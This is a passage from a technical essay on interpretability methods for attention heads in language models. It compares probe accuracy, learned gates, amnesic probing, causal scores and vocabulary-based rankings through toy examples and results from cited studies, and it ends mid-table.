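The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the head's contribution, and it depends on all the later layers. If the researcher deleted every layer above the head, the probe would still train exactly as before, because its gradient doesn't depend on those layers.

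Suppose the head outputs $(3, 1)$ for positive reviews and $(-3, 1)$ for negative ones. A probe with $\theta = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ gives the right label a probability of 95% for every review. If the later layers don't use this head's output, $g_i$ is zero, and no setting of the gate changes the answer.

The gate is causal because the researcher changes the head's contribution and runs the rest of the model with that change. Gradient descent doesn't make the gate causal, since it also fits the probe. It only determines which interventions the researcher tries. The average indirect effect is causal for the same reason as the gate, and it involves no training. The least-squares corrections in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* are also interventions.

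### Readable heads and used heads

A toy model shows how the two methods can give different results. Let $t$ be the sentiment of a review, +1 or −1, and let each of four heads output a single number. Heads A and B both output $t$. Head C always outputs 1, and head D outputs +1 or −1 at random. The later layers compute the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" as $4AC$, so head C's constant output lets head A affect the result, while heads B and D have no effect. With all four heads in place, the correct answer's logit is always 4 higher than the other's.

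| | Later layers use the head | Later layers ignore the head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Probe can read the sentiment** | Head A: probe accuracy 100%, margin falls from 4 to 0 on removal | Head B: probe accuracy 100%, margin stays at 4 |
| **Probe can't read the sentiment** | Head C: probe accuracy 50%, margin falls from 4 to 0 on removal | Head D: probe accuracy 50%, margin stays at 4 |

Probe accuracy ranks the useless head B as high as head A and misses head C. Gates keep A and C and drop the others, but they don't show that only A carries the sentiment. A researcher who uses both methods can tell all four heads apart.

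Heads A and B have identical outputs on every review, so no method that uses only head outputs can distinguish them.

Even when a head in a real model passes both tests, this doesn't prove that the model uses the sentiment in that head. Some entries of the head's output might carry the sentiment while the model uses only other entries, which carry something else, such as the fact that the answer should be a single word. To settle this, a researcher has to remove only the sentiment from the output.

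### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's accuracy may also overstate what a representation contains, because the probe is a trained model too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has the same random tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

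| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large probe is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably help.

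The choice of measure can also change where a property seems to be located. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

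*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation holds no information about them. That assumption is doubtful because a representation that identifies a word already holds most of what a probe needs to look up the word's random tag. The paper's prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, which penalises probes that learn most of the task themselves instead of extracting it from the representation.

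Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the information is present. In the toy model, a probe on head B would pass any control task that a probe on head A passes.

### Information that the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models carry properties that can't help them with their task. The task, like ANLI's, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a model choose the right answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the probe accuracies for one of their models, a recurrent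 network that averages its hidden states:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probe reads each property about equally well whether or not training gave the model any reason to represent it.

Much of this information comes from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the same kind of network scored 61.4% on tense, compared with 82.5% using the pretrained vectors. A transformer's heads could similarly pass along properties of a word that were already in the hidden state.

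The control was imperfect because the rules used to sort sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The study also didn't test transformers. Still, a few cases are enough to show that a task doesn't necessarily require the information a probe can read.

### Removing a property instead of a head

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They train a linear probe to find the direction that best predicts a property, then remove that direction from the hidden state. If the probe's direction is $w$, with length 1, the new hidden state is

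$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing the direction $w = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Researchers then train a new probe on the altered states, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition is needed because a model may store a property along many directions. For the same reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

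They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted the right word 94% of the time before any removal, and measured how often it still did afterward. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
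| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identifies phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing the boundary information slightly raises BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers accuracy by 32 points, whereas removing random directions lowers it by less than 5. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them takes out nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowers accuracy almost as much. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.87), although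 with six data points, only a very strong correlation could have been significant.

The finding that removing phrase boundary information does not hurt BERT's predictions applies to only one layer and one kind of input. In these tests, the word BERT had to predict was visible in the sentence, so BERT could mostly copy it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

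In the hidden-word experiments, probes could read the 12 parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most harm around layer 3, with another peak at layer 12. A researcher who relied on probes would have looked for this information mainly in the last layers and missed the early ones.

The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 13 points of their usual accuracy. Removal may also take out correlated properties. Giving BERT the correct part of speech again and retraining its final step brought its accuracy at predicting words back above the original level, which suggests that little else was lost. For grammatical relations, accuracy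 recovered only to 74%.

A gate removes everything that one head contributes, so it can't identify which property mattered, whereas amnesic probing removes one property from the whole hidden state without identifying which heads wrote it there. Erasing a property from a single head's output would combine the two methods and answer the question about sentiment that remained open in the toy model.

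### Choosing heads by probe accuracy

Many researchers who want to change a model's behaviour still use probes to choose attention heads, because probes are easy to train. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, a method for making models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 examples, and trained a linear probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to tell the true answers from the false. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on the fifth of the examples held out for validation.

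They rank the heads by this accuracy, take the top $K$, and shift the output of each as the model writes its answer:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here $v$ is a direction that points from false answers towards true ones, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

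The shift is an intervention, so the gain is good evidence that these directions can influence the answer. The ranking involves no intervention, so it may include heads like B, whose output the model ignores. Shifting those heads is wasted effort. Even a successful shift doesn't show that the model normally uses the head to decide what to say. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and that of LLaMA's own answers, which they take as a sign that the model holds information about truth that doesn't reach its output. If they are right, some of the highest-ranked heads belong in the "readable but ignored" part of the table, at least until the shift makes their signal strong enough to affect the output.

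*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes with small neural networks, on the grounds that more accurate probes lead to a better choice of heads. Hewitt and Liang's results cast doubt on this reasoning, since the extra accuracy may come from the probe learning the task itself. A control task for each head would show how much of the extra accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

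### Estimating necessity and sufficiency from observations

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, object to choosing heads by probe accuracy because it is only a correlation. They want to reduce toxic output, and they rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature $Z$ and an outcome $Y$, this is the probability that the outcome would occur with the feature and would not occur without it:

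$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y,\; Y(Z \neq z) \neq y\big)$$

This definition is causal, because $Y(Z = z)$ is the outcome if someone set the feature to $z$. To measure it directly for a head, a researcher would have to run the model with different head outputs. CausalDetox instead estimates a lower bound from recorded activations. For each head, it fits a linear model that predicts whether a sentence is toxic from the head's output $a$ and from $c$, a list of 32 numbers that summarises what the heads have in common, such as the topic of the sentence. Let $d_i$ be the part of the prediction for sentence $i$ that comes from the head and $e_i$ the part that comes from the summary, both measured from their averages. The head's score is

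$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(d_i^2 + 2 d_i e_i\right) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left[(d_i + e_i)^2 - e_i^2\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. The right-hand side makes the score easier to interpret. It is the variation in toxicity that the regression predicts with the head included, minus what the summary contributes without it. The score is therefore closer to a linear probe with a correction for shared information than to an ablation. It involves no change to the model, and it would be the same for heads A and B.

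Wang and colleagues don't claim full causal identification of the language model. The score has a causal meaning only if the 32 numbers capture everything that affects both the head and the label. Even then, the label describes the sentence the model reads, not what it writes next.

The causal score may still choose better heads than probes do. Wang and colleagues chose heads each way and applied the same kind of shift as inference-time intervention, in four models and on three datasets. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. Average toxicity was lower with the causal score in all 12 cases, by 0.01 to 0.05, though the error ranges overlap in eight. In a more controlled test on Llama 3 8B, with 36 heads and a shift tailored to each prompt, toxicity fell from 0.250 to 0.245 with random heads, 0.204 with heads chosen by probes, and 0.173 with heads chosen by the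 causal score. Heads chosen by probes thus achieved more than half the reduction of those chosen by the causal score, and far more than random heads did.

The interventional check is in an appendix. Wang and colleagues ablated the top heads of each ranking in Llama 3 8B, without any shift, and measured the toxicity of the model's output on one dataset. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable and often less fluent.

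| Heads ablated | Toxicity, CausalDetox ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, CausalDetox ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 16.1 | 30.5 |

Ablating the heads that probes ranked highest barely reduced toxicity and damaged the text much more than ablating the heads that causal attribution ranked highest. This is what we would expect if probes pick heads that carry information about toxicity but that the model uses for other purposes. The experiment is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of ranking, but it covers one model and one dataset and did not test ablating random heads. The largest drop in toxicity, 0.041, is also not much bigger than the uncertainty of 0.034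 that Wang and colleagues report for the unaltered model.

The abstract describes the selected heads as a minimal set that is necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Ablating 36 of them leaves 84% of the toxicity, so they can't be necessary in the usual sense. The paper doesn't report a test of sufficiency, which would keep only these heads and ablate the rest. For comparison, Nam and colleagues checked CHG's gates against patching, and both of those methods intervene in the model.

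The abstract of CausalDetox also reports a sevenfold speed-up in choosing heads, but the paper's timings are 27 seconds for the probes and 6 seconds for the new score, a factor of 4.5. Both times are small compared with the hour or so of computing needed to collect the activations.

### Ranking heads by the words they favour

Other observational methods compare a head's output with the model's vocabulary, so they need no trained probe. The matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits has one vector for each token. If a head's output points along the vector for "France", the head directly raises that token's logit.

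Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use this to find heads that specialise in a topic. To look for country heads, they record each head's outputs on a set of questions and keep only the vectors for country names. They approximate the outputs by repeatedly adding the vector that best matches what is still unexplained, refitting the combination each time. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen country vectors explain, typically after 50 additions.

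The researchers checked the ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads. With eight heads reversed, the model did noticeably worse on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect. A simpler ranking, by the average logit each head gives to country names, found heads whose reversal hurt both kinds of question equally. This shows that a ranking can find important heads that have no special connection with the topic.

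The method also worked for toxic language, although the lists of toxic words were incomplete. Reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of its original level on one benchmark and 49% on another. Choosing the heads by the simpler ranking reduced it to 71% and 68%, and choosing them at random changed it to 113% and 95%. When only eight heads were reversed, the simpler ranking did slightly better on the second benchmark.

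Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than ablating it because it changes the hidden state by $-2a$ instead of $-a$. The model then receives a signal against countries rather than no signal. The experiments by Basile and colleagues show that these heads can suppress a topic, but not that the model would fail to name countries without them.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, apply a related idea to in-context learning. They separate recognising which labels are possible (task recognition) from working out which one fits the query (task learning). Let $\text{Proj}(a)$ be the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The score for task recognition is its length, $\lVert\text{Proj}(a)\rVert$. The score for task learning is

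$$\frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert\text{Proj}(a)\rVert}$$

where $u_{y^*}$ is the vector for the right label. Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the review is positive:

| Head output | Task recognition | Task learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(3, 3, 0)$ | 4.24 | 0 |
| $(2, -1, 0)$ | 2.24 | 1.34 |
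| $(0.02, -0.01, 0)$ | 0.02 | 1.34 |

The head in the top row raises both labels equally, so it helps the model answer with a label but not choose the right one. The average indirect effect tends to miss such heads. The bottom row shows a weakness of the task-learning score. Dividing by the length removes the effect of size, so a head that contributes almost nothing can score as highly as one that decides the answer.

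In Llama 3 8B, the recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. On average, the top 10% of induction heads rank around the top 20% for task recognition but only around the middle for task learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the possible labels. Because the recognition and learning scores come from head outputs alone, they also ran ablations and shifted the hidden state. They report that the two groups of heads affect the two parts of in-context learning separately.

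Ranking heads by vocabulary can miss heads that affect later layers instead of the output directly. If a head's signal made later heads attend to a country but was unrelated to the names of countries, the head would score low in Head Pursuit even if the model depended on it. Gates would detect this head, just as they detect head C.

### What probes can do that head weights can't

With a probe, the researcher knows what kind of information was found, because the researcher chose the labels. A gate near 1 shows that the task needs the head, but not why. CHG can identify the heads that facilitate syntax tasks, but not which of them track verbs. Head Pursuit can be even more specific than a probe, since it returns words. For one head in layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the top five were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English".

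Probing also takes less computation when a researcher wants to study many properties. The researcher can run the model over the data once, store the activations, and use them to train a probe for each property, whereas learning each new set of head weights requires many more runs of the whole model.

Probing reads activations without changing the model's computation, so it can't trigger the backup heads that complicate ablation. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough for the task, a probe finds the information in both, while CHG typically keeps only one head.

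Probes can also find information that the model uses only in other settings. For example, a head might carry the sentiment of a review but play no part in naming the film's director. Gates fitted to the director task would close that head without showing that it matters for a different question. Gates fitted to LLaMA's ordinary answers likewise could not have revealed the gap between those answers and what probes found in its heads.

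Training a probe to predict the result of an intervention combines the two approaches. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict which hidden states from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares each probe with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

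### Head weights can overfit too

Learning head weights requires fewer parameters than probing. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B produces 128 numbers before the output projection, so fitting a linear probe to every head takes about 131,000 parameters, compared with 1,024 for one gate per head. But 1,024 is still a lot when data are scarce, as in CoCHI, which fits that many gates to at most ten questions.

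Gates overfitted to ten questions do have a causal effect on those questions, but the effect doesn't carry over to others. A researcher can detect this only by testing the gates on prompts that weren't used to fit them.

Head weights can also learn the task themselves, as Hewitt and Liang's large probes did and as SITE's success with random vectors suggests. A control task could measure how well gates can do this. The researcher would assign each query a random answer from the same list, fit gates to these answers, and compare their loss with that of gates fitted to the right answers. If the gates can produce the random answers almost as well, a low loss on the right ones is poor evidence that the model does the task in the open heads. Fitting masks to a model with random parameters is a related control.

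## When learned weights fail to show location

A researcher who fits gates to antonym prompts might find that about 260 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to keep the model's accuracy. This would not prove that the model works out antonyms in those heads, even if the gates also work on new prompts. A different 260 heads might do equally well, or training the gates might have assembled a solution that the intact model never uses. Closing the other heads may also have changed what the remaining ones do. Even heads that the intact model does use may only pass on what other components worked out.

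### More than one set of heads can do the task

Take the two redundant heads from the first section, whose answer margin is $4(a + b - ab)$, and add a penalty of 0.5 for each fully open gate. If the task loss is the shortfall from the full margin of 4, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = 4(1-a)(1-b) + 0.5(a+b)$$

| Gate $a$ | Gate $b$ | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
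| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The penalty makes training drop one head but gives it no reason to prefer either, so different runs may keep different heads.

Averaging the gates over several runs doesn't help, because the average of the two solutions sets both gates to 0.5, which has three times the loss of either solution. Counting how often each gate opens and which gates open together is more useful. Over many runs, each of these two gates would be open about half the time and they would almost never be open together, whereas the gate of an indispensable head would be open every time.

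Nam and colleagues counted this way over their ten fits for each model and task. The table shows the range across the four Llama models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 13.8–47.2% |

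Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one fit. On commonsense, fewer than 5% of heads always facilitated in three of the four models, compared with 18.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the sufficient sets overlap little.

Even the direction of a head's effect can change between fits. In Llama 3.2 1B, 72.1% of heads facilitate syntax in at least one fit, and 57.2% interfere with it in at least one. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads must facilitate syntax in one fit and interfere with it in another.

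The fits still agree far more than they would by chance. In an average fit, a quarter of heads facilitate syntax. If each fit picked that quarter at random, about 95% of heads would facilitate syntax at least once in ten fits, and fewer than one in 800,000 would do so every time. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads do so at least once, and 1.4%, or about 14 heads, do so in all ten fits. Results for mathematics are steadier, partly because over half of all heads facilitate it in a typical fit, but random picking at that rate would still give only 0.2% of heads that facilitate it every time.

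Some of the variation may be noise in the gates of heads that hardly matter, rather than a sign of separate solutions. Keeping only the heads that all the sets share would help to show which it is. If the model can still do the task, the sets differ only in unimportant heads. If it fails with the shared heads but works with each full set, it has separate solutions.

SITE, which blends stored task activations into heads, gives a clearer example of separate sets. Park and colleagues restricted it to one third of the layers at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new weights for each third.

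| Layers available to SITE | Heads | Accuracy on 57 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third (0–9) | 320 | 81.5% |
| Middle third (10–20) | 352 | 84.9% |
| Last third (21–31) | 352 | 44.4% |
| All | 1,024 | 90.0% |

The first and middle thirds have no heads in common, yet either alone beats the 76.8% the model scores with ten examples in the prompt. Park and colleagues infer that task signals are spread across the layers. A narrower reading is that the task can enter the model at several depths. An activation inserted in layer 5 passes through the hidden state to later layers, so heads there can use it whether or not SITE changes them.

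They also conclude that inserting task activations into late layers alone can't work. Late heads may still contain task information despite the low score, since even a perfect description of the task may be useless with few layers left to act on it. Running each third with random vectors would show how much of each score depends on the stored activations.

### Are circuits identifiable?

A statistical model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable too. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In this network, they found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR correctly on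 their own. Each subnetwork could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 for hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 for hidden layers of five. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. However, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. A language model learns many tasks, so it may have fewer explanations per task than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

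Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 by making training avoid its earlier solution. They learned a mask over edges for the sentences about Mary and John, then learned another with an extra penalty on the edges already selected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \text{sigmoid}(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set that the earlier mask selected, and $l_e$ is the learned number that controls whether edge $e$ is open. The two masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total. Both were 100% accurate with every other edge set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

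Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives are a normal part of how the model operates, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. Their tests don't establish this, because they tested each set with all other edges set to zero. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names. But the remaining edges included 93% of the second set, which is perfectly accurate by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are necessary, or the second set works only when the other edges are set to zero. Restoring only the shared edges would show which explanation is correct.

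Masks over individual parameters can vary even more. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) learned masks over GPT-2 small's parameters to find those whose removal makes the model lose particular facts. Masks from three seeds shared about 3.7% of their combined parameters. Removing the combined set erased the target facts more thoroughly than removing one seed's set, so no single set held everything the model knew about them. Removing the combined set also did more damage to other knowledge.

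Whether alternatives appear also depends on the threshold for success. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. In one example, the model answers "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their activations from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changes the answer to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting a full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same.

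These alternatives were much more common when the right answer had only a narrow lead. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the other 13 cases. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it makes sense that many small groups can reverse a narrow lead. Reporting the margin as well as the accuracy would show whether a set looks replaceable only because the task is easy to disrupt.

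Other work suggests that better methods can reduce the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits vary between prompt samples, and vary more in larger models. In reply, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) modified the gradient method, which made circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each more similar without making them less faithful to the model. It also found that different sentence templates use distinct circuits, so a fit that mixes templates may combine several circuits into one.

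*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97.3% between runs with 40 different seeds, although it studied image models. However, a method can give the same result every time even when another result would be equally good. For example, a method that always broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered head would always pick head $a$ in the toy model, even though head $b$ would work equally well.

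*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) tested learned masks on two transformers with known circuits, built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's parameters. The masks recovered both circuits exactly. Learned masks can therefore find the right circuit when one was designed into the model, but we can't infer from this how many circuits a trained language model has.

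Sets of heads that tie on one test may differ on others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Comparing sets on new kinds of prompts could therefore rule some out.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always be necessary. To control a model's behaviour, any set of heads that works may be enough. But a researcher who monitors an ability by watching a few heads would miss every run in which the model uses other heads.

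### Training may build a new solution

Fitting head weights may teach the model something, because the weights are trained parameters. SITE far outperformed ten-example prompting on the tasks about the letters in a word, and it did better on average even when it inserted random vectors. So its weights can't only have marked where the model keeps an ability that the prompt already brings out. Saglam and colleagues found no visible pattern in the LTV's weights, which shows that learned weights can perform well without revealing a location.

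A mask of 1,024 binary gates can store at most 1,024 bits. Picking an answer from 1,000 words takes about 10 bits, so the mask could memorise no more than roughly 100 answers. In practice it can store far less, because gates can only scale what the heads produce. Testing on new queries would expose memorised answers, but not a new rule that works on every query. SITE's gains on the letter tasks come from such a rule.

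A mask can make even an untrained network perform a task. According to *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) and others found subnetworks that performed a task with their random initial parameters. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes such subnetworks as about as accurate as full trained networks, and says later work found the same in transformers. In these experiments, only the choice of which parameters to keep was fitted to the task, so that choice must have supplied the ability.

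Some researchers check learned masks by repeating the training on a random model. Cao, Sanh and Rush used random models as controls in 2021. *Break It Down* (2023) repeats its procedure unchanged on randomly initialised models, because equal success there would mean that a mask's behaviour didn't depend on anything the original model had learned. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) applies the control to attention heads. It learns gates on a frozen model to look for sets of heads that follow different grammatical rules, then prunes random networks in the same way to check that the sets aren't a by-product of pruning.

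Head gates will probably pass this control more easily than parameter masks. Llama 3.1 8B needs only 1,024 gates, one for each head, while one mask in *Break It Down* covers 19.4 million parameters. A random transformer also has no knowledge of antonyms for gates to select. If gates work on the trained model but fail on the random one, they must depend on something that training supplied. However, they may still combine the trained model's heads in a way that the model never does without them.

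A better test of whether the intact model uses the selected heads is to ablate them in that model. Suppose SITE selects 500 heads for antonyms. The researcher can give the intact model ten worked examples, ablate those heads, and compare the result with ablating 500 random heads. If the model uses SITE's heads to process the examples, ablating them should hurt performance more. The researcher can also compare the gated model's errors with the intact model's. A gated model that gives the same wrong answers as the intact one is more likely to be using the same mechanism than one that only matches its accuracy.

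However, training can raise accuracy without building anything new. Gates that insert nothing can also improve the answers by closing interfering heads, which would let the model use an ability it already had.

### Unusual activations and compensation

The head in the earlier film-review example outputs $(3, 1)$ for positive reviews and $(-3, 1)$ for negative ones. Its average output is $(0, 1)$, which it never produces. A gate of 0.5 turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1.5, 0.5)$, which weakens the constant second number along with the sentiment. Learned weights make changes like these in hundreds of heads at once, so later layers may receive hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

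Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about this. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention may activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still help researchers predict and manipulate the model. This is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but it doesn't show that the pathway is active in an ordinary run.

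Yavuz shows how much results can depend on the replacement value. He selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B based on how setting them to zero affected the model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B.

| Intervention | Change in answer margin |
| --- | --- |
| Set the 12 neurons to 0 | −27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to 0 | 0% |
| Give the 12 neurons their average over other capital questions | 0% |
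| Give them their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Give them their values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

The group also seemed to generalise, since zeroing it lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But its activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. Zeroing therefore removed a constant that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry anything specific to a question. The tests with random neurons and new questions had not shown this.

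The neurons might still carry information about the task, since every replacement value came from another capital question. Testing this requires replacement values from prompts for other tasks.

Learned weights are also harder to interpret when later layers compensate for a missing head. Suppose head A supplies a margin of 4, and a backup head B supplies up to 3, only to the extent that A is missing. With gates $a$ and $b$, the margin is $4a + 3(1-a)b$. Each open gate adds a penalty of 1.5.

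| Open gates | Margin | Margin minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4 | 1.0 |
| A only | 4 | 2.5 |
| B only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A in the intact model lowers the margin only from 4 to 3, so A seems to do little. Learned gates work better here because the penalty also applies to B. With B closed, A contributes its full 4 units to the margin, and the best solution keeps only A open.

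Training may not reach that solution. If it starts with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, opening A's gate raises the margin at a rate of $4 - 3 \times 0.9 = 1.3$, which is less than the penalty, so the gate closes. B's gate opens because its rate, $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, exceeds the penalty. Training ends with only B open, so the researcher would have located a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model.

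Measuring each selected head's direct contribution to the answer in a run without ablation would reveal this, since B's contribution would be zero. But a low direct contribution isn't enough to dismiss a head, because many useful heads affect the answer only through later heads.

### Carrying, computing and passing on

Suppose that head X works out the rule "give the opposite" from the examples, and head Y copies the rule to the last token. Head K outputs the same vector on every prompt, and later layers need that vector to answer. Closing any of the three gates ruins the answer, so the gates treat the heads alike. Patching can separate them:

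| Head | Gate closed | Clean output patched into a shuffled run | Same patch, with Y held at its shuffled output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (works out the rule) | Task fails | Task restored | No change |
| Y (copies the rule) | Task fails | Task restored | Not applicable |
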